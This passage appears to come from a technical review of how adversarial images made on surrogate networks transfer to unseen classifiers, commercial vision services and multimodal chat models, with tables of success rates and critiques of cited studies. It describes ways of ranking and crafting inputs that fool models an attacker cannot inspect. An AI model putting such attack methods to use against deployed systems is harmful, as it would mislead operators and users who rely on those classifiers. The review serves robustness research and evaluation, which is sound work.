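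Transfer between retrained networks has been much weaker on ImageNet. Kurakin and colleagues trained two copies of Inception v3, a large convolutional network, with different starting weights and a different order of training images. They altered 1,000 photographs with a budget of 16/255, twice the budget in the CIFAR-10 tests. For comparison, they tested an Inception v3 with a different activation function, the formula that each neuron applies to its input, and the newer Inception v4. The table shows how often each network gave any wrong label to the inputs that fooled the first copy.

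| Attack | Second copy of Inception v3 | Inception v3 with another activation function | Inception v4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single step | 56% | 58% | 47% |
| Many steps, away from the true label | 46% | 45% | 33% |
| Many steps, towards the least likely label | 13% | 13% | 9% |

When the second copy was the surrogate, the three rates for the first copy were 58%, 41% and 15%. The differences between the two directions are small enough to be sampling error.

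Most of the drop in success rate came from retraining. For the single-step attack, the rate fell by 44 percentage points between the surrogate and its retrained copy, and by only 9 more when the unseen model was Inception v4. Changing the activation function made no clear difference. So for these closely related designs, knowing the exact architecture helped an attacker fairly little.

Many of the transferred errors also left the true label among the network's five highest-ranked labels. Kurakin and colleagues repeated the measurement, counting an error only when the true label was outside the top five. The transfer rate of the many-step attack that pushes inputs away from the true label fell from 46% to 15%, while the single-step attack's rate fell only from 56% to 50%.

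Kurakin and colleagues suggest that many-step attacks transfer less well because they overfit to the surrogate's particular weights. On CIFAR-10, however, the many-step attack transferred better. When Mądry and colleagues tested transfer between their ordinary-width networks, the unseen model kept 32.9% accuracy under a single-step attack and 6.6% under the many-step attack. Part of the conflict comes from how the two groups counted. Mądry and colleagues included every photograph, and when Kurakin and colleagues did the same, the single-step attack and the many-step attack away from the true label were almost equal, at 52% and 51%. Even so, the many-step attack had no advantage on ImageNet and a large one on CIFAR-10. The studies used different images, architectures and budgets, so we cannot tell which of these was responsible.

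A very small perturbation limit can also keep the transfer rate low. Levy and colleagues crafted inputs on one ResNet-50, changing each pixel value by at most 1/255, and tested them on another ResNet-50 trained on the same ImageNet photographs. The inputs fooled the first network 98% of the time and the second about 20%. Levy and colleagues describe the two networks as identical in design but do not say whether all the training settings were the same, so the seed may not be the only difference.

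Retraining also made a large difference outside image recognition. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues, 2025) found that attacks on Google's file-type classifier succeeded about 35% of the time against a retrained copy, compared with 90% against the original.

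## Can anyone tell in advance which inputs will transfer?

Nobody can be certain that a particular adversarial input will fool a network they have never seen. But an attacker who makes many candidates and tests them on a few of their own networks can pick out inputs that transfer far more often than average. Katzir and Elovici emphasise the uncertainty and conclude that transfer is "not much of a threat to real-world systems", while Levy and colleagues conclude nearly the opposite, emphasising that attackers can select their inputs.

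### The argument against prediction

Katzir and Elovici's argument has four steps:

1. An input transfers only if the original and the altered version lie on opposite sides of one of the unseen model's decision boundaries.
2. The training images, the learning algorithm and the random starting weights together determine where those boundaries run.
3. An attacker may know the images and the algorithm but not the random weights, so they cannot tell on which side of the boundary their input will fall.
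4. Attackers who cannot afford to fail need certainty, so they will not rely on transfer.

The first step follows from the definition of transfer, and good evidence supports the second, but the third is weak. Retraining moves a boundary, but not necessarily past the altered picture. An input pushed well past the surrogate's boundary often fools retrained networks too, even if the attacker doesn't know exactly where their boundaries are.

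Katzir and Elovici measured how much transfer probability varied between inputs and took wide variation as a sign that prediction is hard. They did not build a prediction method and test it. When they tested their digits on random forests, the standard deviation was 0.37, compared with 0.18 for neural networks, and they concluded that transfer to forests was even harder to predict.

Prediction is easier when inputs differ in how likely they are to transfer. If every input had the same 36% chance of transferring, no test could find one with a better chance. If instead 36% of inputs fooled every network and the rest fooled none, testing each input on a single network would identify all the ones that transfer.

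Their CIFAR-10 results are close to the second case. An input with transfer probability p fools two independently trained networks with probability p². Of the inputs that fool one retrained network, the share that also fool another is therefore

(average of p²) / (average of p) = (mean² + variance) / mean.

An attacker who trained one extra copy of the network and discarded every input that failed to fool it would raise the success rate from 36% to about 92%. This figure comes from the mean of 0.36 and the standard deviation of 0.45, since (0.36² + 0.45²)/0.36 ≈ 0.92, and it assumes the published standard deviation is correct. By the same calculation, the rate for the digits would rise from 8% to about 49%. Requiring an input to fool more networks can only raise these rates further.

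The low correlation between an input's success on neural networks and on random forests is better evidence for their view. It suggests that an attacker who does not know the unseen model's design may learn little from testing inputs, because the test may use the wrong kind of classifier.

### How sure does an attacker have to be?

The fourth step rests on the fugitive at the airport, who Katzir and Elovici think needs "absolute certainty". No method of getting past a border offers that, because disguises and forged passports also fail. An attacker who gains B from success and loses C from failure should go ahead when p × B is greater than (1 − p) × C, which means when

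p > C / (B + C).

If getting caught is nine times as bad as success is good, an attack is worthwhile only if its chance of success is above 90%. If getting caught is 99 times as bad, the threshold is 99%. In the first case, an attacker could sensibly refuse an 80% chance and accept a 95% one, so they need to know the probability. Attackers can also test an input on their own networks first and not use it if it does badly.

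Katzir and Elovici are right that an average transfer rate is of little use to someone choosing which inputs to use. That person needs the rate for the inputs they would choose. But *With Great Backbones Comes Great Adversarial Transferability* (2025) still cites Katzir and Elovici's stronger claim as a demonstration that reliably predicting whether a specific input will transfer is "nearly impossible".

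### Ranking the candidates

Levy and colleagues tested prediction directly. They used CIFAR-10, ImageNet, a set of chest X-rays in three classes and a set of road signs in 58 classes. Their networks came from five families: DenseNet, EfficientNet, ResNet and two kinds of vision transformer, ViT and Swin. In each test they

1. crafted untargeted inputs on one surrogate with PGD, with a budget of 1/255 for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for the other datasets;
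2. showed the inputs to three other networks, the scoring networks, and ranked them by how little confidence those networks had in the true label;
3. showed the inputs to the unseen model and counted the successes among those at the top of the ranking.

The study excluded photographs that the classifier mislabelled before the attack. The attacker's networks all had different architectures from the unseen model, except that when the unseen model was a ViT, the scoring networks included a ViT of another size.

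Their measure, transferability at k, is the success rate of the k highest-ranked inputs:

transferability at k = (number of the top k inputs with f(x′) ≠ y) / k.

If an attacker ranks 1,000 altered stop signs and 47 of the top 50 fool the unseen model, transferability at 50 is 94%. Transferability at 1,000 is the ordinary transfer rate.

The table shows their results averaged over the 20 pairs in which the surrogate and the unseen model came from different families. The figures in parentheses are for a perfect ranking, which requires access to the unseen model's answers.

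| Dataset | All inputs | Top 5% | Top 10% | Top 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 31% | 98% (100%) | 94% (100%) | 86% (100%) |
| Chest X-rays | 32% | 94% (100%) | 88% (100%) | 78% (100%) |
| CIFAR-10 | 23% | 81% (100%) | 71% (97%) | 58% (87%) |
| Road signs | 6% | 54% (67%) | 37% (49%) | 27% (31%) |

On ImageNet, the top 5% succeeded at least 93% of the time for each of the 20 pairs, so not knowing the architecture made little difference. Rates on CIFAR-10 varied more, from 61% to 95%.

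The separate scoring networks seem to matter. Levy and colleagues also ranked inputs using only the surrogate, either by its confidence in the unaltered photograph or by how much random noise changed that confidence. These rankings helped in only 45 of 100 combinations of architectures, and then only for the top-ranked input.

In *Transferability Ranking of Adversarial Examples* (2022), the first version of this study, Levy, Elovici and Mirsky covered the case that Katzir and Elovici had considered, in which the networks differ only in their random seed. They crafted inputs with a single-step attack on one ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 and tested them on eight others. The average success rate was 55.5% for all the inputs and 99.6% for the top-ranked fifth.

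The perfect-ranking figures come from PGD alone, although the published tables print them beside results for two other attacks. The tables therefore don't show how close the ranking came to perfect for those other attacks. In one road-sign test, for example, the top 5% of single-step inputs succeeded 60% of the time, even though the supposed maximum was 20%.

The final version also gives only one rate for each pair of architectures and doesn't measure how much that rate would change if someone retrained the unseen model. The attacker's networks also learned from the same training images as the unseen model. Jalwana, Akhtar and colleagues (2025) found in *On Transfer-based Universal Attacks in Pure Black-box Setting* that knowing the unseen model's training data and number of classes inflates transfer scores, so a real attacker may do worse.

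### Why the road-sign rates are low

The success rates on road signs were low mostly because so few inputs transferred at all. If 6 of 100 altered signs fool the unseen model, the top 20 can contain at most those 6, a success rate of 30%. For the top 5%, the ranking reached a success rate of 54% out of a possible 67%, about the same fraction of the maximum as on CIFAR-10. For the top 20%, it came closer to the maximum than it did on CIFAR-10. Levy and colleagues instead describe the road signs as hard to rank. They suggest that the dataset of about 3,000 images was too small to produce similar surrogates, and that resizing may have damaged the images.

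The samples were also tiny. Judging by the published fractions, the top 5% contained two images when ViT was the surrogate and 15 to 20 for the other surrogates. Without the ViT surrogate, the average transfer rate is 4% for all inputs and 45% for the top 5%, with a maximum of 59%.

### Choosing the alteration instead of the photograph

A malware author can choose among thousands of files, but someone who wants to falsify one patient's X-ray can only choose among different alterations of it, which helps much less. In the study's first version, Levy, Elovici and Mirsky made five altered copies of each CIFAR-10 photograph. A copy picked at random fooled the unseen model 81.1% of the time, and the copy with the best score fooled it 89.0% of the time. A perfect choice would have reached 94.6%.

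Even that gain depended on knowing how the operator processes images. When the operator compressed each picture before classifying it, the random choice succeeded 35.4% of the time and the best-scoring one 35.7%. Also compressing the pictures before scoring them raised the best-scoring choice's success rate to 52.4%.

The final version uses 27 alterations of each of 100 images and reports much larger gains. Levy and colleagues conclude from these gains that ranking is remarkably effective for a single specific image, but their tables don't support this, because after choosing the best alteration of each image, they ranked the images too and reported results for the top 5%, 10% and 20%. The top 5% is five images, so each success rate for that group is a multiple of 20%, and five successes out of five are compatible with a true rate as low as 55%.

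The extra choice of alteration also brought no visible improvement. For the same 20 ImageNet pairs, the average was 97% for the top five images and 80% for the top twenty, compared with 98% and 86% when the attacker chose only among images. Nearly all the gain came from choosing the image, which fits Katzir and Elovici's finding that transfer depends much more on the starting image than on the alteration. An attacker who can pick the image benefits from this variation, but one who must use a particular image may have one that transfers poorly.

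### Other attempts at prediction

*Hybrid Batch Attacks* (2019) ranked inputs two years before Katzir and Elovici's paper. Its test used 1,000 photographs and a CIFAR-10 network trained to resist adversarial inputs. The attacker first tried the inputs that fooled the most of its three ordinary networks, and broke ties in favor of inputs that had needed fewer attack steps.

| Successes wanted | Attempts needed, ranked | Attempts needed, random order |
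|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.4 | 11.4 |
| 10 | 20 | 101 |
| 20 | 54 | 200 |
| 50 | 218 | 497 |

The advantage shrinks as the attacker wants more successes, because the best candidates run out. With two resistant networks instead of the three ordinary ones, the first input worked in all five runs.

Raina and Gales (2023), in *Identifying Adversarially Attackable and Robust Samples*, tried to predict how vulnerable a photograph would be to attack from its unaltered version. They trained a detector using three networks and tested its predictions on a fourth with a different architecture. They attacked the fourth network directly, so they measured each photograph's vulnerability on that network, not whether a particular adversarial input transferred to it.

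An F1 score combines the share of a detector's selections that are right with the share of the target cases it finds, and a perfect detector scores 1. On CIFAR-100, the detector scored 0.57 at finding photographs that none of the four networks would mislabel without a large change, compared with 0.07 for a method based on the three networks' confidence. It almost never identified photographs that were easy to attack only on the fourth network, with scores below 0.02.

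Such photographs were rare, however. If they make up a share q of the dataset, selecting every photograph gives an F1 of 2q/(1 + q). Raina and Gales report the best F1 over all possible cut-offs, including the one that selects every photograph, so q must be below 1%. Weaknesses found only in the unseen model were hard to predict, but an attacker could do well without using them.

### Predicting a chosen label

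There is much less evidence on targeted attacks. Levy and colleagues define transferability at k for a chosen label but test only untargeted attacks. *Hybrid Batch Attacks* mentions similar patterns on its other networks, including some used in targeted attacks, but gives no ranking figures for targeted attacks. An obvious score to try is the scoring networks' average confidence in the chosen label.

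Because targeted attacks rarely succeed, even a perfect ranking would have a limited success rate. If 2% of inputs produce the chosen label, at most 40% of the top-ranked 5% can succeed. But an attacker who needs only one success could make 10,000 candidates and would only have to find one of the roughly 200 that work. We don't yet know whether three scoring networks are enough to find one.

### What an operator should measure

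An average transfer rate understates the risk from attackers who choose their inputs. If an operator measures an average of 31% on ImageNet, a randomly chosen input fails about two times in three, but one drawn from the top 5% of a ranked set fails about one time in fifty. Blocking senders after a few failed attempts also protects less than the average suggests, because an attacker can send the best candidates first.

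Levy and colleagues therefore recommend testing a model against the top-ranked inputs. An operator can rank inputs with separate scoring networks and set k to the number of attempts an attacker could realistically make. An operator who crafts inputs on several surrogates, as *Quantifying the Risk of Transferred Black Box Attacks* recommends, could rank the inputs from each one. The unranked rate is still worth reporting because it determines the highest possible score at each k and is closer to what an attacker can expect when they have to use one particular picture.

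## How often does a chosen wrong label transfer?

In 2016, an adversarial input that made one ImageNet network give a chosen wrong label made another network give that label less than 2% of the time. The best attack in a recent large comparison, with a perturbation budget of 16/255, succeeds 78% of the time on average against ordinary convolutional networks. Against networks trained to resist adversarial inputs, it averages 11% to 13%.

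### One surrogate, then four

Liu and colleagues made the first large measurement, using 100 photographs and five networks: three ResNets of different depths, VGG-16 and GoogLeNet. Inputs crafted on one network always produced the chosen label on that network. They produced the same label on another network between 0% and 4% of the time, with an average of about 1.6% over the 20 pairs of source and target networks.

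Untargeted inputs with changes of the same size (a root mean square of about 23 steps) fooled the other networks 61% to 95% of the time. Making the targeted changes larger did not make the chosen label transfer more often. For every pair of networks, the chosen label transferred at most 10% of the time, even when the researchers counted any appearance in the unseen model's top five labels.

They then crafted each input to raise four networks' average confidence in the chosen label, and tested it on the fifth.

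| Unseen model | Best single surrogate | The other four networks as surrogates |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | 4% | 38% |
| ResNet-101 | 2% | 43% |
| ResNet-50 | 3% | 46% |
| VGG-16 | 2% | 24% |
| GoogLeNet | 1% | 11% |

The inputs made with four surrogates also had larger changes, with a root mean square of about 30. But larger changes had not helped when only one surrogate was used, so most of the gain probably came from using more networks. The ResNets, which each had two closely related networks among the surrogates, were the easiest to fool.

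Two years later, Zhang and Li (2018) wrote in their survey *Adversarial Examples* that inputs made on one model can fool a different one "with a similar probability". This was badly wrong for chosen labels, since Liu and colleagues' success rate had fallen from 100% on the original model to about 2% on a different one.

### The 2017 competition

*Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues, 2018) describes a public contest between attacks and defences that Google Brain ran in 2017. Teams submitted 91 untargeted attacks, 65 targeted attacks and 107 defending classifiers. The organisers ran the attacks on 5,000 secret photographs, with budgets drawn at random from 4/255, 8/255, 12/255 and 16/255. An attack's score was the share of its attempts that succeeded across all photographs and defences.

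A team called TSAIL won both attack tracks with versions of the same method. Each step of its attack followed a running average of recent gradients, which was meant to keep the search from settling on a weakness that only the surrogates had. The team scored 78% in the untargeted track and 40% in the targeted one.

Even the 40% figure overstates how well chosen labels transferred. TSAIL had seen no targeted transfer in its own tests, so it attacked several well-known public networks directly, presumably hoping that defenders would use them. The defences in second and fourth place both relied on networks that TSAIL had attacked.

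Other leading teams had the same difficulty. Sangxia Huang, who came second in both attack tracks, made untargeted inputs that fooled an unseen Inception v4 about 92% of the time at 16/255, but concluded that the targeted version "does not transfer well and is not robust". The team that came third in the targeted track found that inputs made on a single network almost never got the chosen label from other networks. Every targeted attack in the competition scored zero against at least one defence, while the best untargeted attack by this measure succeeded at least 34% of the time against every defence.

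### Better ways to aim

One response was to attack the outputs of a network's middle layers, known as its features, instead of only its final label. Inkawhich and colleagues trained a small yes-or-no classifier for each label to recognise it from the features of a given layer. Their attack altered a photograph until its features looked like those of the chosen label and unlike those of the original. The method needs a separate classifier for each label at each layer, so covering four layers of an ImageNet network, which has 1,000 labels, would take 4,000 classifiers.

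Muzammal Naseer and colleagues (2021) instead trained generators, networks that take any photograph and produce the change to apply to it. They trained each generator for one chosen label, to bring the surrogate's responses to altered photographs closer to its responses to real pictures of that label. This training also takes a lot of data and computation, but the finished generator can alter new photographs quickly.

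Zhao, Liu and Larson showed in *On Success and Simplicity* (2020) that much simpler attacks could do as well. Researchers had usually stopped after 20 steps or fewer, which is enough for an untargeted attack but far too few for a targeted one. Zhao and colleagues ran 300 steps and randomly resized and padded the picture as they went, so that the change would depend less on details of the surrogate. Huang had found that random transformations made targeted attacks fail even on the surrogates, but the competition allowed only five seconds per photograph, so Huang's attack may have run too few steps to benefit from them.

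They also changed the loss. Let z be the surrogate's score for the chosen label and p its confidence in that label. The usual loss for a targeted attack, called cross-entropy, is −log p, and Zhao and colleagues replaced it with −z. The gradients with respect to z are

- cross-entropy: p − 1;
- the new loss: −1.

Once the surrogate is 99% confident in the chosen wrong label, the gradient of the cross-entropy loss with respect to that label's logit is only −0.01, while the gradient of the logit loss is still −1. Zhao and colleagues argue that the usual attack, which uses cross-entropy, therefore stops improving too early.

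This explanation is probably incomplete. The attack uses only the sign of the gradient for each pixel, so shrinking the whole gradient by a factor of 100 would not change the step. The gradients of the two losses also differ in direction. Minimizing cross-entropy widens the gap between the chosen label and its closest rivals on the surrogate, and another network may have different rivals. The new loss just keeps raising the chosen label's score.

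At 16/255, with 1,000 photographs and 300 steps, the new loss gave these targeted rates:

| Surrogate | ResNet-50 | DenseNet-121 | VGG-16 | Inception-v3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | – | 72.5% | 62.7% | 9.4% |
| DenseNet-121 | 43.7% | – | 38.7% | 7.6% |
| VGG-16 | 11.2% | 13.2% | – | 0.9% |
| Inception-v3 | 2.9% | 5.3% | 3.7% | – |

Liu and colleagues had measured a transfer rate of 1% from ResNet-50 to VGG-16, with larger changes to the photographs. The two studies used different photographs and chosen labels, but these differences are unlikely to explain a rise to 62.7%. The extra steps and the new loss worked best together. From ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121, the two losses were almost equal after 20 steps, at 26.9% for cross-entropy and 29.3% for the new loss. After 300 steps, cross-entropy reached 42.6% and the new loss reached 72.5%.

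The average rate over all 12 pairs is only 23%. ResNet-50 is by far the best of the four surrogates and a common choice in later papers, so the main rates those papers report may be much higher than an attacker would get with another surrogate.

The success rate also depends on which wrong label is chosen. When Zhao and colleagues targeted the label ranked second for the original photograph, the new loss succeeded 83.8% of the time and cross-entropy 89.9%. When they targeted the label ranked last, the rates fell to 52.8% and 25.1%. A researcher who tested only second-ranked labels would therefore have wrongly concluded that cross-entropy was the better loss.

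For a comparison with Naseer and colleagues' generators, they used ten chosen labels and two sets of surrogates.

| Surrogates | Unseen model | Generators, 16/255 | New loss, 16/255 | Generators, 8/255 | New loss, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | DenseNet-121 | 79.6% | 75.9% | 37.5% | 44.5% |
| ResNet-50 | VGG-16 | 78.6% | 72.5% | 46.7% | 46.8% |
| Four ResNets | DenseNet-121 | 92.9% | 99.4% | 63.2% | 92.6% |
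| Four ResNets | VGG-16 | 89.6% | 97.7% | 66.2% | 87.0% |

The generators did slightly better than the simple attack with one surrogate and the larger budget. With four surrogates, the simple attack did better at both budgets, and by more than 20 points at 8/255. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the generators rely on drawing recognisable patterns of the chosen label, which takes a larger budget.

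They compared their attack with a later version of the feature method only on images that started as random noise and could be changed without limit. From ResNet-50 to VGG-16, the feature method succeeded 48.1% of the time and the new loss 74.2%. This suggests that the new loss is better at producing the chosen label, but it doesn't show how often a slightly altered photograph would transfer.

Matching features can still improve a finished attack. *Two Heads Are Better Than One* (2024) takes an adversarial input, adjusts it further and averages the results along the way. For inputs made with cross-entropy on DenseNet-121, this raised the targeted rate on VGG-16 from 11.3% to 50.3%.

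### Does adding surrogates keep helping?

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Black-box Adversarial Attacks*, tested attacks with 1 to 64 surrogates. (The first author is Chuan Liu, not the Yanpei Liu of the 2016 study.) They chose surrogates at random from a collection of 64 public networks with many different designs. They altered 100 photographs with a budget of 8/255, aiming for "cat", "car", "ship", "deer" or "bird", and tested them on seven unseen models. With T surrogates, the success rate roughly followed

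success rate = α log T + C.

Each doubling of the number of surrogates therefore adds about the same amount. The researchers report an improvement of over 30% on ordinary classifiers. If they mean percentage points gained between 1 and 64 surrogates, each of the six doublings added about five points.

Further gains of this kind soon require many more surrogates. Suppose an attack succeeds 20% of the time with one surrogate and 50% with 64, gaining five percentage points with each doubling. Reaching 55% would take another 64 surrogates, and reaching 100% would take 65,536 in total if the trend held. The trend must eventually flatten, because no success rate can exceed 100%.

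The slope α depended on the unseen model's architecture, while C also varied with the chosen label and other settings. With few surrogates, the rate varied widely depending on which ones the researchers picked, so comparing one set of two surrogates with one set of four could be misleading.

Adding surrogates helps much less if the attack combines them badly. Chuan Liu and colleagues found that the gradients of different networks often cancel out when an attack averages them. With TSAIL's momentum method, the combined gradient shrank towards zero as the number of surrogates grew. Liu's group avoided this with an attack that searches for weaknesses the surrogates share.

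Their theory predicts that doubling the number of surrogates, T, halves the gap between the attacker's loss and the best possible value. For the cross-entropy loss, the predicted gap is D/(2T), where D is the number of pixel values. With 64 surrogates and a colour photograph 224 pixels square, that is about 1,176, but the losses they measured were mostly between 0 and 10. The formula describes the limit of extremely large T and assumes that the surrogates are drawn independently from the population. The researchers accept that their public networks don't meet the independence assumption, and they treat the theory only as motivation.

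### Thirty-one unseen models

Meixi Zheng and colleagues ran a much broader test in *Seeking Flat Minima over Diverse Surrogates for Improved Adversarial Transferability*. They crafted targeted inputs from 1,000 photographs at 16/255 and tested them on 31 networks. All the attacks used five surrogate designs, two of which were trained to resist adversarial inputs.

Their own attack, DRAP, looks for an altered picture that still works after another small change that weakens the attack. They base this approach on a theoretical bound. DRAP also uses 40 versions of each surrogate, saved during extra training. The table compares DRAP with a basic many-step attack and two stronger ones, SIA and AdaEA. SIA transforms different parts of the picture at random, and AdaEA is designed to combine several surrogates well. "Transformers" here includes some networks with a similar overall structure.

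| Unseen models | Basic attack | SIA | AdaEA | DRAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary convolutional networks | 5.4% | 62.0% | 34.6% | 77.6% |
| Ordinary transformers | 0.5% | 41.5% | 18.9% | 56.4% |
| Resistant convolutional networks | 0.0% | 0.1% | 13.3% | 13.4% |
| Resistant transformers | 0.0% | 0.0% | 11.4% | 11.4% |
| All 31 | 1.8% | 29.4% | 21.2% | 43.5% |

Zheng and colleagues' claim that DRAP leads by a significant margin across the unseen models holds only for the ordinary networks. On the resistant ones, DRAP did no better than AdaEA. Part of its lead may come from the saved versions, which gave it 200 surrogates while the other attacks had five.

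Resistant surrogates alone were not enough to fool resistant unseen models. SIA used the same two resistant surrogates, but the resistant unseen models almost never gave its inputs the chosen label. Zheng and colleagues suggest that a targeted input has to fall in a small region that all the networks assign to the chosen label, and that resistant training makes this region even smaller.

Chuan Liu and colleagues report that using more surrogates raised targeted success against two resistant networks by over 20%, with half this budget. But those networks were trained with an older method that mainly protects against single-step attacks, while most of the resistant networks in Zheng and colleagues' test were newer. Two papers can therefore reach different conclusions about "adversarially trained" models without contradicting each other.

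### Commercial image classifiers

Commercial services rarely use ImageNet's labels, so researchers have to decide which answers are close enough to the chosen label. Liu and colleagues sent their inputs to Clarifai, a company that labels images. They judged that 2% of the inputs made on VGG-16 and 18% of those made on four networks received labels close to the chosen one. For an image aimed at "stupa", a type of Buddhist monument, Clarifai's answers included "Buddha" and "temple".

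Later studies tested Google Cloud Vision, which returns up to ten labels per picture. They counted a success if the chosen label, or one with a similar meaning, appeared anywhere in the list.

- Zhao and colleagues succeeded with 18 of 100 images at 16/255, using four surrogates of different designs. Untargeted success was 51%.
- *Boosting the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks with Reverse Adversarial Perturbation* (2022) reports success with 342 of 500 images (68%), using only ResNet-50 as the surrogate. The attack it was meant to improve succeeded with 232 (46%).
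- *Minimizing Maximum Model Discrepancy for Transferable Black-box Targeted Attacks* (2022) trained generators with ResNet-50 at 16/255 and tested five chosen labels. The rates ranged from 23% to 61%, compared with 0% to 26% for Naseer and colleagues' generators.

The range from 18% to 68% is weak evidence of which attack is best, because the tests differed. Zhao and colleagues note that the service returned only labels with at least 50% confidence, whereas the two 2022 papers describe a list of ten. The 61% was for "bulldog", but the researchers also accepted "dog", a much easier target. Google may also have changed its classifier between the tests. *Everywhere Attack* (2025) still found the service much harder to fool than the networks tested locally.

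### Models that describe pictures

Chat models that accept pictures answer in sentences, so there may be no label to match. Chuan Liu and colleagues asked each model to describe an altered photograph, then asked a GPT model whether the description mentioned the target. They used 12 versions of CLIP as surrogates. CLIP is a network that learns to match pictures with captions. It turns a picture into a list of numbers representing its content, and the attack changes the photograph until its numbers resemble those for a picture of the target.

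The table gives the average success rate over the five targets, with the lowest and highest in parentheses.

| Model | 8/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 47% (22–58%) | 86% (52–99%) |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50% (23–68%) | 86% (55–99%) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 38% (18–56%) | 73% (42–91%) |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 32% (16–40%) | 78% (50–92%) |

The paper's summary gives a success rate of over 90% for GPT-4o. At 16/255, this held for "cat", "ship" and "bird", but the rate was 89% for "deer" and 52% for "car". All four models date from 2024 or earlier. Their makers have since released much more capable models, which may be easier or harder to fool.

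These rates are not comparable with the matching rates for classifiers. A description can mention a cat and still describe the original scene correctly, while a classifier has to rank the chosen label above 999 others. Some photographs may also have already contained the target. About 60 of ImageNet's labels are kinds of bird, so a random set of 100 photographs would probably include several birds unless the researchers removed them. Asking the same question about the unaltered photographs would show how much this affects the rates.

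The researchers also used a stricter test, which rejected images that a GPT model rated as badly distorted. At 8/255, the success rate on this test was over 30% for most targets. Other studies compare the model's caption with a caption of the target picture and count a success if the two are similar enough. Their success rates depend on the similarity measure and the cut-off, so 80% in one of those studies could mean something quite different from 80% in the table.

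Targeted attacks probably transfer much less often when the target is more specific. *Watch What You Pretrain For* (2022) suggests that this is why targeted attacks on speech recognition rarely transfer. A vocabulary of 170,000 words allows about 10²⁶ five-word sequences, whereas CIFAR-10 has ten labels. Making a chat model produce an exact sentence chosen by the attacker would be much harder than making it mention a cat, which is closer to the CIFAR-10 task.

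### Is there a ceiling?

The success rates of individual attacks level off as the number of steps increases. In transfers from ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121, the success rate with Zhao and colleagues' new loss rose 34 percentage points between 20 and 100 steps, but only nine more by 300 steps. With cross-entropy, it rose three points over those last 200 steps. More steps alone would probably not have brought either attack close to 100%.

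With better surrogates (four ResNets), the same attack reached a targeted success rate of 99.4% on DenseNet-121. The level at which a curve flattens therefore reflects the attack and its surrogates more than any general limit on targeted transfer.

On Inception-v3, for example, no single surrogate in Zhao and colleagues' test produced the chosen label more than 9.4% of the time. They suggest that the network's complicated design may be responsible. *Two Heads Are Better Than One* almost doubled the rate from ResNet-50, but the rate was still low. Yet when Zhao and colleagues used five surrogates, including two close relatives of Inception-v3, the rate was 85.5% after only 100 steps. The single surrogates were probably too different from Inception-v3.

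Larger budgets explain some of the high rates, but not the improvement since 2016, because Liu and colleagues' changes were larger than 16/255 allows and almost never transferred from a single surrogate. Still, halving the budget to 8/255 lowered the transfer rate of Zhao and colleagues' attack by 26 to 31 points with one ResNet surrogate and by 7 to 11 points with four. Extra surrogates can therefore make up for much of the loss from a smaller budget, at least when the unseen models are ordinary convolutional networks.

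The chat models' average rates fell more, by 35 to 46 points, when the budget was halved. Chuan Liu and colleagues also found that the changes looked more like the target as they added surrogates. They describe attacks at 16/255 and above as turning into image generation, in which the original photograph has almost no influence. If a faint cat is visible in the altered picture, an answer that mentions a cat is partly right, so the rates at 8/255 are better evidence of a shared weakness.

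At 4/255, the best attack that Wang, Zheng and colleagues tested almost never produced the chosen label, but it used only one surrogate, a ResNet-50. Testing dozens of surrogates at the same perturbation size would show whether the small perturbation or the reliance on one network limits the attack.

Resistant networks may often withstand a direct attack too, so a normalised transfer rate would help to show how far the 11% to 13% on these networks could be improved.

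## Why do separately trained networks share mistakes?

Separately trained networks share mistakes largely because they learn many of the same patterns from similar data, including patterns too faint for people to notice. Each network also has weaknesses of its own. A good explanation has to account for why many adversarial inputs don't transfer and why, when one does, the unseen model often gives a different wrong label than the surrogate does.

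### How many weak directions do two networks share?

An attack usually changes a picture in one direction, but many other directions also lead to a wrong label. In *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, Tramèr and colleagues estimated how many of these directions two networks have in common. The loss rises fastest along the gradient, and a change that points only partly along it still raises the loss, but by less. The cosine of the angle between the two, α, is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. If a change needs a cosine of at least α to succeed, the largest possible number of successful changes that are all perpendicular to each other is

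k = 1/α², rounded down,

because the squares of the gradient's cosines with perpendicular directions cannot add up to more than 1. With α = 0.2, there is room for 25 directions.

The researchers built such sets for MNIST digits and tested every change on a second network. The changes were large, about 0.18 per pixel on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Type of network | Directions that fooled the surrogate, average per digit | Directions that also fooled the unseen model |
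|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 44.3 | 24.9 |
| Convolutional | 15.2 | 2.2 |

Between the convolutional networks, the single best direction transferred 69% of the time, but only about 15% of the directions in the larger sets transferred. Most of the separate ways to fool one network therefore failed on the other, which is consistent with partial transfer.

The figure of 25 shared dimensions may count some weaknesses more than once. Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) point out in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries* that the method clips pixel values to the valid range after choosing the directions, so the directions don't stay perpendicular. Most of an MNIST image is black, the lowest possible value. Clipping cancels any darkening of those pixels but keeps the brightening, which makes different changes more alike. Two random changes to an all-black picture would start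 at about 90° to each other and end at about 71°. Paiton and colleagues checked 100 digits and found no pair of changes that was still exactly perpendicular. The changes could still span 25 dimensions without being perpendicular.

The researchers' own method keeps the pixels in range throughout the search. It finds the shortest change that fools the network, then the shortest one perpendicular to that, and so on. It had found 50 directions for each of 100 CIFAR-10 photographs when the researchers stopped it. A change of length 0.25 (the square root of the summed squared pixel changes) in the closest direction fooled an ordinary ResNet-50 on 98 of the photographs, and a change of the same length in the tenth direction fooled it on 89. Random mixtures of the directions usually led to a decision boundary at a similar distance. Adversarial inputs therefore fill large, continuous regions around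 a photograph, rather than the isolated pockets Szegedy and colleagues had suggested.

Two networks' weaknesses are more likely to overlap when these regions are large, but Paiton and colleagues studied one network at a time and did not test transfer. They did train MNIST networks with five random seeds, and found that the distance from an image to the decision boundary varied less between seeds than between images. This may help explain why some images transfer much better than others, although two networks' boundaries can be equally far from an image but in different directions.

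### How can boundaries align when gradients don't?

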